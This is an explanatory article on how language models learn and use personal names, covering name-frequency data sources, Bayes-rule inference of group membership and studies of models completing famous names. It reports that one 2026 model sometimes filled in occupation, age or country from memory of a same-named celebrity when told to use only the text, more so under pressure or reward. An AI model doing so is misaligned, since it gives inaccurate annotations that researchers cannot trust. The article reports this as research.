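# What Personal Names Show About What Language Models Know of People

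## How common a name is and how often its bearers are written about

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It can use a personal name in a prompt to guess what sort of person is meant or to identify a particular person. "Maria Gonzalez" suggests a woman, probably with family roots in a Spanish-speaking country, and a model can adjust its answer accordingly even if its training text held nothing about any particular Maria Gonzalez. That guess depends on how the name is distributed across a population. Identifying "Hillary Clinton" as the American politician depends on how much people have written about her and how little they have written about anyone else with that name.

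### How a model learns anything about a name

Developers measure a model's training text in tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a whole word or a fragment of one, from a fixed vocabulary. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) lists openly released models trained on about 3 trillion to nearly 17 trillion tokens. Different models divide words differently. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has a single token for "Nancy", while OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 splits the name into "N" and "ancy" (An and Rudinger, 2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*). An and Rudinger also found that White names and male names are more likely than others to have their own token, which fits earlier evidence that White men's names occur most often in training text.

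At each step of training, the model takes in a passage up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token came next, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. Nobody types in facts about people, but on news text a model that predicts "Trump" after "Donald" will be right more often than one that doesn't. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that GPT-2 had learned to do this even when given only the first name.

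Knowledge in the weights is what a model can state from training alone, without web search or supplied documents. Many chatbots can also search the web. The software adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model uses them as it would use text the user had pasted in. A chatbot with search may describe a village dentist accurately from her practice's website even though its weights hold nothing about her, so good answers from such a system are weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

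### Bearers, mentions and shares

A name's bearer count is the number of people in a population who have it, according to census or birth records. A person's mention count is the number of times that individual is named in a text collection, such as a year of news or a model's training data.

A person with a rare first name can be in the news about as often as a person with a common one. Shwartz and colleagues compared how often the US news media mentioned people with how common their first names were in the 1990 census. Hillary Clinton had 373,952 mentions and Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, had 322,466. Robert was the third most common man's name, while Hillary ranked 788th among women's names. Donald Trump had 2,844,894 mentions and a first name that ranked 15th, and Bernie Sanders had 97,104 mentions and a first name that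 ranked 757th.

Shwartz and colleagues connect the mismatch to reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what is ordinary and focus on what is unusual or newsworthy. Millions of Roberts live ordinary lives that no one writes about. It is therefore unreliable to use a text collection to estimate how many people have a name, or to use a census to infer whom a writer means by it.

What bears most directly on whom a writer means is the share of mentions, the fraction of all uses of a name in a text collection that refer to one particular bearer. If m_i is the number of mentions of person i, and the sum runs over everybody called n, then

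> share of mentions of person i under name n = m_i / (sum of m_j over all bearers j of n)

The number of people with a name affects this formula's result only through the denominator. When more people share a name, more of them have usually been written about. The numbers in the following table are invented, with about one mention for each ordinary person.

| Invented name | Bearers | Mentions of the most-mentioned bearer | Mentions of everyone else | Largest share |
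|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, with one celebrity | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98% |
| Common, with one celebrity | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.8% |
| Common, with no celebrity | 2,000,000 | 50 | 2,000,000 | 0.0025% |

The two celebrities are equally famous, but in this text the rare name refers to its celebrity about 98% of the time, and the common name refers to its celebrity only about 5% of the time. To reach a 98% share, the celebrity with the common name would need 100 million mentions, a thousand times as many as she has. For the common name without a celebrity, there is no sensible guess about which bearer is meant.

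Real text is less even than this. A common name tends to have several famous bearers, who reduce one another's share of its uses. Uses of "Robert" are divided among Robert Mueller, Robert Kennedy and the many Roberts who aren't famous. The share also depends on how much of the name is written. Almost every use of "Robert Mueller" in American news of 2018 meant the special counsel, whatever his share of "Robert" may have been.

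Measuring the exact share of a name's mentions that refer to one person would require deciding which Robert is meant by every "Robert" in the collection. Counting full names is more practical, but it misses some mentions. Shwartz and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that nearly every "Hillary Clinton" in print is the politician, but they point out that writers also call her "Hillary Rodham Clinton", "H.R.C." or just "Hillary", and a search for the usual full name finds none of these. Some names also refer to things other than people, such as the state of Virginia and Hurricane Irma.

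### Knowing a person and guessing at a group

An and Rudinger ask in what year Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born. The answers are 1723 and 1894, and neither can be inferred from the surname. A model that gets them right has information about the economist and the blues singer as individuals. Recognition, in this strict sense, means stating a specific, true and hard-to-guess fact about the person named.

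Group inference means guessing a person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, age or class from their name, without knowing the individual. AlNuaimi and colleagues tested this in twelve models by giving them a name and asking for details such as the person's gender, race and date of birth. Part of their test used people with Wikipedia entries, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. A model that gives the right nationality for such a person may have inferred it from the sound of the name or retained it from the article, as AlNuaimi and colleagues acknowledge. A fact that is hard to guess from the name is therefore a better test of recognition than an easy one, such as the nationality of a Jean-Pierre.

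The arithmetic of group inference is Bayes' rule. Write P(g | n) for the probability that a person belongs to group g given the name n. Then

> P(g | n) = P(n | g) × P(g) / P(n)

Here P(n | g) is the fraction of the group who have the name, P(g) is the group's fraction of the population, and P(n) is the fraction of the whole population who have the name. *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, by Word, Coleman and colleagues, provides figures for the surname Zhang in the United States. Asians and Pacific Islanders made up 3.7% of the people in the file. The published counts imply that about 327 in every 100,000 of them were called Zhang, compared with 12.3 in every 100,000 of the whole population. The rule gives 0.00327 × 0.037 / 0.000123, or about 0.98, as the fraction of Zhangs who were Asian or Pacific Islander. A small group can therefore account for nearly all the bearers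 of a name if the name is rare enough outside the group.

Many names are much less informative. Jackson was the 18th most common surname in the same census, and 53% of its bearers were Black, so anyone who assumed that a Jackson was Black would be wrong almost half the time. People can also easily confuse the share of a name's bearers who belong to a group with the share of the group who have that name. Only about one in three hundred Asian Americans is called Zhang, but this has no bearing on how safe it is to assume that a Zhang is Asian American.

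### Where the counts of names come from

Researchers use records that governments and lenders collected for other purposes to find how many people have a name and how likely those people are to belong to a given group. Nearly all of these records are American, and each leaves some people out.

The ranks that Shwartz and colleagues used come from the Census Bureau's 1990 lists of first names and surnames. The Bureau compiled these from a sample of 7.2 million records, about 3% of the population, from a follow-up survey that checked the census count. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, notes that the top 1,000 male and top 1,000 female names covered about 86% of Americans. The lists have little or no information on the names of the rest, and the Census Bureau's *Genealogy* page warned users that a name's absence means "only that it is reasonably rare", not that it doesn't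 exist.

After the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau published only surnames. The 2000 file draws on almost 270 million people, among whom Word and colleagues counted more than 6 million different surnames. About 4 million of these had a single bearer, though many were probably mistakes, such as people writing their whole name in the space for the surname. The 275 most common surnames covered 26% of the population. The public file keeps the 151,671 surnames with at least 100 bearers, which leaves out about one person in ten. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) observe in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* that such lists can miss disproportionately many people from minorities, especially Asian Americans.

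The U.S. Census Bureau resumed publishing first names on April 14, 2026, when it released name tables from the 2020 census. According to its *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, the complete files list 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames, again limited to names with at least 100 bearers. The files break down first names by sex and by race and Hispanic origin. Earlier papers, including Tzioumis's, say that the Bureau offers no such breakdown for first names, which was true when they were published.

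The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that the ten most common men's first names in the 2020 tables cover 16% of men, while the ten most common women's first names cover a little under 8% of women. Sherwood News reports that about 3.5 million men gave the name Michael or a close variant, and almost 1.8 million women gave the name Mary. All else equal, a famous woman therefore shares her first name with fewer people than a famous man does.

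The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) reports that the new files still give only national counts and don't combine first names with surnames. Nobody can use them to look up how many James Garcias there are. Multiplying the frequency of James by the frequency of Garcia gives a poor estimate, because families with Hispanic surnames choose first names differently from other families. The Bureau also alters the counts slightly to protect privacy, which leaves some negative numbers in its research files.

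Birth records show how many babies were given a name each year, but not how many of them are still alive. The Social Security Administration publishes the first names on Social Security card applications for US births from 1880 onward. Its *Background information for popular names* explains that many people born before 1937 never applied for a card, that names with fewer than five occurrences in an area are left out for privacy, and that variants such as Caitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelyn are counted separately. The data also exclude immigrants, and Tzioumis put the foreign-born at about 13% of the US population. Newsday reported that Liam and Olivia had led the lists of newborns for several years, while Michael and Mary led the 2020 census. The yearly birth figures are useful for guessing a stranger's age, but the census is better for counting the living adults who have a name.

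Before 2026, researchers had to use other sources to link first names to ethnicity. Tzioumis used about 2.7 million first names from mortgage applications made in 2007 and 2010, on which applicants had stated their race. His list includes only 4,250 of the 91,526 different first names in those applications, because he generally required at least 30 people per name. He also accepted names with 15 to 29 bearers if all the bearers of a name belonged to one group, which is why the list includes Tomislav and Takashi.

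*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) compares a sample of mortgage applicants with the 2010 census. The sample is 82.6% White and 4.2% Black, against 66.1% and 12.4% in the census. In terms of Bayes' rule, the list has the wrong P(g), which skews every probability calculated from it in the same direction. Kozlowski and colleagues correct this by scaling each group up or down to its census size. For example, 13.5% of people called Doris in the raw list are Black, and applying the correction to the published shares raises the figure to about a third.

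The correction makes the doubtful assumption that Black mortgage applicants have the same mix of first names as Black Americans generally, and likewise for every other group. Among White people, 2.6% are called Michael in the mortgage data, but only 1.7% are in the voter records that Rosenman and colleagues compiled. They suspect that the difference is partly due to sex, since they estimate that about 44% of the people in the mortgage data are women, compared with almost 54% of the voters.

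Those voter records are much larger, with about 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, which ask voters their race when they register. Rosenman and colleagues compiled them to improve estimates of ethnicity from surname and address. They pooled seven files per state and dropped any name with fewer than 25 appearances. A voter who stayed on the rolls throughout appears seven times, so a name needs only four such voters to be included. This makes the list far better than the others for rare names. It excludes people under 18, non-citizens and anyone who never registered.

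For most surnames, the southern voters match the nation well. Rosenman and colleagues compared their group probabilities with those of the 2010 census and found correlations of 95% or higher for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, but only 16% for everyone else. The two sources differ greatly for Locklear, a traditional surname of the Lumbee, a Native American people of North Carolina. The census puts 77% of Locklears in the residual "Other" category that includes Native Americans, while the voter files list 80% as White. Some researchers have instead used Wikipedia, which includes people from outside the United States. However, everyone in its biographies is at least somewhat notable, and AlNuaimi and colleagues describe the biographies as about 75% White and 80% male.

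The census, Social Security, mortgage and voter lists cover only people living in the United States, but language models learn from text from all over the world. The surname Ali ranked 876th in the 2000 US census, with 36,079 bearers. It is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East, so a researcher who classed it as rare based on the American count would be wrong about most of the people who have it.

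## When a first name alone calls up a famous person

A reader who sees "Hillary" in an American newspaper will usually think of Hillary Clinton, while "Robert" brings nobody in particular to mind. A language model trained on such text should behave similarly, because the best prediction of the word after a name depends on what share of the name's mentions refer to each person who has it. Grounding is when a model treats a first name alone as a reference to one well-known person. Shwartz and colleagues measured it in 2020 in eight text-generating models. Those models are long obsolete, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

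### Predicting the surname

The researchers gave each model prompts that ended in a first name and looked at what came next. One prompt was the name by itself. The others put the name after "A new report from CNN says that", "A newly published biography of" or "I want to introduce you to my best friend,". A surname is a natural continuation in a news report but an odd one when introducing a friend.

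They used greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable token at each step. They counted a hit if this produced the intended famous person's surname, with or without a middle initial. The famous people came from two lists, one of the people US news media mentioned most in 2018 and one of the television network A&E's picks for the most influential people of the millennium. The published percentages fit lists of 71 and 64 people.

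A model may link a first name to a famous person even when it doesn't follow the name with the surname. After "Hillary" it might continue with "said", and the sentence could still be about Clinton. Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

They published detailed results for eight names in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The table gives the most probable continuation of each prompt and the probability of its first token. The first-name ranks come from the 1990 census, with men's and women's names ranked separately.

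| Person | Rank | Mentions in 2018 | Name alone | Best friend | CNN report | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 15 | 2,844,894 | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 34.1% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% |
| Hillary Clinton | 788 | 373,952 | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 46.5% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% |
| Robert Mueller | 3 | 322,466 | B. Reich, 2.1% | no surname | Mueller, 82.2% | F. Kennedy, 13.5% |
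| Bernie Sanders | 757 | 97,104 | Sanders, 66.8% | Sanders, 24.9% | Sanders, 95.9% | Sanders, 84.8% |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | 66 | 65,863 | Netanyahu, 10.8% | no surname | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% |
| Elizabeth Warren | 5 | 58,370 | a comma, 4.7% | no surname | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% |
| Marco Rubio | 363 | 56,224 | Rubio, 15.2% | no surname | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% |
| Richard Nixon | 7 | 55,911 | B. Spencer, 2.1% | no surname | Nixon, 17.3% | Nixon, 76.8% |

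### Two pairs of politicians

Hillary Clinton had only about 16% more mentions than Robert Mueller in 2018, but GPT-2 XL completed their first names very differently. Given "Hillary" alone, it gave "Clinton" a probability of 80.9%. Given "Robert" alone, its most probable continuation was the initial "B", which led to Robert B. Reich, a former labor secretary. Elizabeth Warren and Marco Rubio, who were less famous, show a similar contrast. Warren had about 4% more mentions than Rubio, but "Marco" led to "Rubio" with a probability of 15.2%, while "Elizabeth" led to a comma.

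In both pairs, the model named the politician with the rarer first name, as the share of mentions would predict. Enough coverage can make up for a common first name, as it does for Trump, who has more than seven times as many mentions as Clinton.

The model had learned about Mueller and Warren too. After the prompt about a CNN report, "Robert" led to "Mueller" at 82.2% and "Elizabeth" to "Warren" at 90.1%. Most Roberts in the training text may have been other people, but a Robert in a CNN report was much more likely to be the special counsel. The biography prompt led from "Marco" to Marco Polo and from "Benjamin" to Benjamin Franklin. The person a first name calls up therefore depends on the surrounding text. Only Donald, Hillary and Bernie led to a politician after all four prompts, including the one about a best friend.

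Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, even when its probability is low. Shwartz and colleagues write that the bare name led to a prominent person in every case but Elizabeth's. They count Robert Reich and Richard B. Spencer, a white supremacist, among these people, and they found the Spencer result troubling enough to call for more scrutiny of training data. But the model does not take every Richard for Spencer. It gave "B" a probability of only 2.1% after "Richard", which leaves at least 97.9% for continuations other than "B. Spencer".

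Eight names can't prove that rarity causes grounding. Shwartz and colleagues picked them as illustrations and ran no statistical test. None of the three names in the census top ten called up the listed politician, which fits the rarity explanation, but these names also have other very famous bearers. "Elizabeth" might not have called up Warren because millions of ordinary people have the name, or because a queen and a film star share it. Separating these explanations would take many more names, including common ones with a single famous bearer and rare ones with several.

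Another problem is that the mention counts are for 2018, so none of the coverage they include can have been in GPT-2's training text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes that text as about 8 million web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. The pages came only from links that other users had rated well enough and that were created no later than December 2017. The mention counts appear to come from Media Cloud's *Media trends from the Top 100 People of 2018*, which covers more than 10,000 US news sources and likewise gives Trump 2.8 million mentions.

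This matters for both pairs. They are well matched in the 2018 news, but nobody has shown that they are matched in the text GPT-2 learned from. Clinton and Rubio ran for president in 2016, when that text was still accumulating. Mueller became special counsel only in May 2017, and Warren's presidential campaign came later still. Clinton probably had a much bigger lead over Mueller in the training text than in the 2018 news, and Rubio may well have been ahead of Warren. Either difference would push the results in the same direction as the rarity of the names.

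The mismatch also makes the models look less prone to grounding than they were. The 2018 list includes Nikolas Cruz, the gunman in a school shooting that February, and Brett Kavanaugh, whom Trump nominated to the Supreme Court that July. A model with no text from 2018 was unlikely to complete "Nikolas" with "Cruz" or "Brett" with "Kavanaugh".

### Web text, Wikipedia and fiction

The type of training text strongly affected which people the models named. The next table shows the percentage of famous people whose surnames each model produced, first when given only the first name and then averaged over the four prompts.

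| Model | Main training text | News figures, name alone | News figures, average | Historical figures, name alone | Historical figures, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Web pages | 50.7% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 33.6% |
| XLNet-large | Web pages | 11.3% | 21.5% | 6.2% | 18.7% |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 14.1% | 15.2% | 35.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT | Fiction | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Of the eight models, GPT-2 XL was the best at completing the names of people in the news, and Transformer-XL was the best with historical figures. These results fit the models' training data. Radford and colleagues had removed all Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training data, and an encyclopedia devotes a far larger share of its text to historical figures than a year of news does. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, was trained on fiction and never produced the expected surname from a first name alone. Novels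 contain many characters named Robert or Elizabeth who have no connection to people in the news.

The models also differ in size and design, so their training text can't explain all the variation in their results. XLNet-large, like GPT-2 XL, was trained mainly on web text, but it completed the names of fewer than a quarter as many news figures when given only the first name. Shwartz and colleagues claim only that the type of text probably explains at least part of the variation.

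The four versions of GPT-2 allow a cleaner comparison because they learned from the same pages. With only the bare name as a prompt, the hit rate for news figures rose with model size, from 22.5% for the smallest version (117 million weights) to 33.8%, 43.7% and then 50.7% for the largest (about 1.5 billion). After the CNN prompt, it stayed between 62% and 66%. The smallest model could already produce the right politician's name when the prompt pointed to the news, and the larger ones relied less on that cue. The larger models were no better at leaving celebrities out where they didn't belong. After the best-friend prompt, the smallest version produced the famous surname for 15.5% of the news figures and the largest for 21.1%.

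### What GPT-2 wrote about a Donald

To see whether grounding affected text longer than a surname, Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 completions of 150 tokens for "Donald is a" and for the same phrase with each of about 200 other names. Most of the names were the most common American ones of the past century, and the rest belonged to people in the news. The researchers then removed the names from the texts and trained a simple classifier to predict from the remaining words which of two names of the same gender a text had started with.

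The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its guesses for a name that were right with the share of that name's texts that it found. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the mean over all names was 0.549, so the classifier could barely tell texts about a typical name from texts about any other. But the score was 0.966 for Bernie, 0.922 for Donald, 0.869 for Hillary and 0.832 for Barack. When GPT-2 XL wrote about a Donald, the text was usually about Trump, or at least about subjects connected with him.

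A high score doesn't always reflect a link to a famous person. Virginia and Irma also ranked near the top, presumably because of the state and the hurricane. The GPT-2 results for politicians were consistent across text lengths. Donald scored 0.885 at 75 tokens and 0.942 at 300. The XLNet results varied with length, and the XLNet-large ranking looks like noise. Brittany and Matthew ranked highest for that model at 150 tokens, with scores above 0.8, but neither was in the top ten at the other two lengths, where no name scored above 0.65.

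Two papers from 2019 had already suggested that a famous person's reputation affects how a model responds to their name. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 4,000 real online comments and replaced a "he" or "she" in each with the names of controversial public figures. They then scored the results with one program for toxicity and another for sentiment. The toxicity program gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged a little over 0.10, and the names of politicians and actors tended to raise the score more than those of musicians and athletes. They estimate that roughly 10 to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label with the name, depending on where the operator sets the threshold.

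Not all of this is error. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing a man to Hitler should get a very different score from comparing him to Gandhi. "I hate" followed by a singer's name is a better test, because it is equally hostile whoever the singer is.

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, used BERT and an older model, ELMo, to estimate how powerful people appear in news articles. Their hardest case was coverage of the sexual harassment allegations against the comedian Aziz Ansari, which partly reversed the usual balance of power. Using the better of two scoring methods, BERT matched human readers' power rankings on 49.3% of pairs, no better than chance. Hiding the person's name from BERT, leaving only the surrounding words, raised this to 59.0%. With the name visible, BERT had drawn on an older portrayal that the articles contradicted.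 Shwartz and colleagues also credit Field and Tsvetkov with finding that much-discussed politicians affect how a model represents their first names, and this is the effect that would extend to ordinary people who share those names.

Shwartz and colleagues measured negative sentiment by running their "is a" texts through a sentiment program and averaging the negative scores for each name. For GPT-2 XL the mean was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Donald scored 0.546, Barack 0.509 and Hillary 0.490. One text from the smallest GPT-2 began by calling Hillary "a most reckless candidate". The most negative name for GPT-2 XL was Alice, though nobody on either list of famous people had that name. When the texts were twice as long, Alice dropped out of the ten most negative names while Donald and Hillary moved to the top, so the result for the politicians is more robust.

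The researchers describe hypothetical software that screens job applications and rejects a candidate named Donald because of the negative sentiment attached to the name. They didn't test such software. Their evidence is that GPT-2 wrote unpleasant things when given only the prompt "Donald is a".

### Swapping the names in a question

The researchers also tested whether a name's association with a famous person could change a model's answer when the text gave enough information to answer correctly. They wrote 26 short templates, each with slots for two people and a question whose answer was one of them. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second is a Luddite, and the model must choose which is more likely to run a personal email server. The answer should depend only on the descriptions, but Hillary Clinton's private email server was a major issue in the 2016 election, so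 a model might choose Hillary even when she is the Luddite. The researchers swapped the two names and counted a flip whenever the model then chose the person with the other description.

Before the test, the models had been trained further on one of two standard tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. In Winogrande, it fills a blank in a sentence with one of two people or things mentioned earlier. Some models had first trained on RACE, a set of reading exercises from school exams.

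| Model | Further training | Probe questions answered correctly | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | SQuAD | 49.6% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE, then SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| XLNet-base | SQuAD | 54.5% | 7.3% |
| XLNet-large | SQuAD | 82.9% | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE, then Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% |

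Hillary was the most disruptive name for RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on SQuAD, flipping its answers in 34.6% of cases. Names without an obvious celebrity, such as Emily and Christopher, also caused more flips than average, so grounding probably isn't the whole explanation. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model understands the questions. XLNet-base got almost half the questions wrong but flipped on only 7.3%, so most of its mistakes had nothing to do with the names.

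The models with flip rates of 15.7% and 0.2% differ in size and in whether they trained on RACE, as well as in the final task, so it is fairer to compare RoBERTa-large with itself. Replacing SQuAD with Winogrande as the final task cut its flips from 9.8% to 2.5% without RACE training, and from 7.7% to 0.2% with it. Because both versions started from the same weights, with the same associations with "Hillary", and differed only in later training, the result suggests that developers can train the effect away.

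Shwartz and colleagues suspect that Winogrande works because it has so many examples in which names are arbitrary labels. If knowing who Hillary Clinton is never helps to fill in the blank, training will favour weights that rely on the rest of the sentence. They didn't test this guess by varying the names in the training data. They also measured only the model's answers to these questions, so the association between Hillary and Clinton may have survived in the weights without affecting those answers.

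Prabhakaran and colleagues had proposed the more direct remedy of swapping the names in the training data for others, so that a model can't learn to depend on them. For a model that can't be retrained, they suggested averaging its scores for the same sentence with many different names.

### Famous names in the models of 2026

Few published studies test bare first names on the chat models of 2025 and 2026. The 2020 method doesn't carry over directly, because a chatbot given the single word "Donald" replies to it instead of continuing it. The closest recent work mostly addresses other questions. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank. The models preferred popular names, but this doesn't show whom they take a name to mean. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that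 asks a model for famous people with the same or a similar name, as a step towards guessing someone's nationality. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), the Chinese model Baichuan-2 had to choose among 20 names, two of which belonged to well-known celebrities. It chose each of the two less than 1% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so fame gave them no advantage.

The most informative recent experiment uses full names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether models that label texts for researchers rely only on the text when it concerns somebody famous. They wrote short passages about an ordinary person and inserted either the name of one of 995 people with heavily viewed English Wikipedia articles or a control name. The control shared only the famous person's first name, shared only the surname, differed from the full name by a single letter, or was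 an unrelated invented name. In late October 2026 they gave 121,594 prompts to each of three models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They instructed the models to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that the label could not be determined.

When asked directly whether they knew of each famous person, the three models answered yes for between 92.7% and 98.8% of them, and gave the right occupation for more than nine in ten of those. But when the text contradicted the facts, for instance by describing a film star as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models ever gave the remembered label instead of the stated one. In 2020, RoBERTa's answers could change with the name even when the text determined the answer. The three models did considerably better, though the results aren't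 strictly comparable because Wang and Song's passages are simpler than the 2020 puzzles.

When a passage didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled it in from what it remembered about a celebrity with the same name. For example, it gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a passage in which she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. With famous names, Luna filled in the occupation in 17.0% of such cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did this with invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did it with any name. Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would reveal almost no errors, even though they could be wrong for someone who only shares the celebrity's name.

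Lasting fame mattered more than the number of page views. The rate for occupations was 30.7% for people whose Wikipedia pages drew readers steadily over the year and 7.3% for those whose pages had a spike in a single month. The difference between the most-viewed and least-viewed thirds of the list was too small to distinguish from chance. The rate also rose from 17.0% to 25.7% when the prompt warned that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, and to 29.3% when it offered a bonus for every definite label. The warning about accuracy thus made the labels less faithful to the text, perhaps because the remembered answers were nearly always true.

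The control closest to the 2020 test shared only a first name with the celebrity, such as a Sheryl with a different surname. It produced no unsupported labels. This is reassuring for people who share a first name with a celebrity, as long as they also give their surname. But it doesn't show how a current model would interpret "Sheryl" alone, because a different surname is itself evidence that the text is about someone else.

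In another part of the experiment, the models rated job applicants' suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. Giving an applicant a celebrity's full name raised the average rating by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna, and made no difference in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Wang and Song had set aside 695 of the famous people to confirm their first findings. The Gemini result held up on these, but Luna's was too weak to pass their corrected test. Sharing only the celebrity's first name had no reliable effect in any of the models.

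Wang and Song found two ways to reduce the rate at which Luna filled gaps from memory to zero. One was to add a reminder to the prompt that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was to replace the name with a placeholder. The reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender, where the text made the gender clear, from 85.9% to 77.7%, possibly because it made Luna rely less on the pronouns too. With the placeholder, accuracy on gender rose to 100% in all three models. But the placeholder works only if the software finds every name in the text, and it doesn't help when the task is to work out who the person is.

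## How mentions in training text become knowledge of a person

GPT-5.6 Luna could give Sheryl Crow's occupation from memory because many people had written about her before OpenAI trained the model. For a model to learn a fact about someone, somebody has to write the fact near the person's name, that text has to end up in the training data, and training has to link the fact to the name strongly enough for the model to recall it when asked. This process can fail at any stage, and it is more likely to fail for some people than for others.

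### Who gets named in the news

Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2020), in *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities*, collected 223,587 news stories from 288 US outlets about 100,486 research papers. They checked whether each story named the paper's first, last and corresponding authors, and found that stories named such an author 41.2% of the time.

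The researchers used a program to guess the ethnic origin of each author's name, then compared authors whose papers appeared in the same journal, on the same topic and in the same news outlet, adjusting for location, prestige and position in the author list. Reporters were 1.2 to 6.0 percentage points less likely to name authors with names from most other ethnic origins than authors with British-origin names. For East Asian and African names, the gap was 4.3 to 6.0 points, which is 10 to 15% of the average rate at which reporters named authors. There was no gap between men and women working on the same topics.

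Distance explains part of this. Reporters named authors at foreign institutions less often, and among those authors, they named the ones with British names most often. At US institutions, reporters named people with Indian, Middle Eastern and Eastern European names slightly more often than people with British names, but they still named people with Chinese names (4.8 points), other East Asian names (3.8) and African names (4.6) less often. Reporters also quoted these US-based authors less and more often credited their institution instead. A model can learn about the discovery and the university from a story about "researchers at the University of Michigan", but the story doesn't add to the discoverer's mention count.

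Peng and colleagues caution that their regressions can't prove discrimination by journalists, some of whom just reprint university press releases. They also didn't study whose papers get covered at all, where there may be further gaps. A 15% lower chance of a mention is small compared with the differences in coverage between individuals, since Donald Trump had thousands of times more coverage in 2018 than almost any scientist. The lower chance probably matters most to people who are in the news only once or twice, because the missing mention may be their only one.

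### From mentions to knowledge

By 2022, researchers had connected models' exposure to a subject with their knowledge of it. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that contained both a question's subject and its answer, and found that models answered better when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and found that models did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views.

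*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia alone, after software had labelled its references to more than 7 million people, places and other things. The researchers could then look up every passage that mentioned a person, including those that a search for the full name would miss because they said only "he".

In the study's largest model, accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked pageviews or the number of passages that mentioned the subject. A footballer could therefore appear in a thousand match reports without the model learning where he was born, if none of them gave his birthplace. The models correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of PopQA as a whole, which consists mostly of questions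 about rare facts. SmolLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on far more text, correctly answered 73% and 14.9%, respectively.

Increasing the size of the models from 170 million to 1 billion weights helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but did little for rarer ones. Commercial models are much larger, so this result doesn't show that they can't learn rare facts. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about random Wikipedia subjects. Ten of the models had published sizes, which ranged up to far more than a billion weights. Among those ten, the score for accuracy and coverage rose with the logarithm of size (a correlation of 0.81).

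Even in the small models, frequency didn't fully determine which facts were learned. Gottesman and colleagues saved copies of their largest model during training and compared them. The model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in ten passages or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand. Among the more frequent facts, those it got right were somewhat more likely to have appeared with both names written out. This suggests that "Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago" may be more useful to a model than "she was born there", though nobody has tested this by rewriting the passages.

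### Counting people in 7.4 trillion tokens

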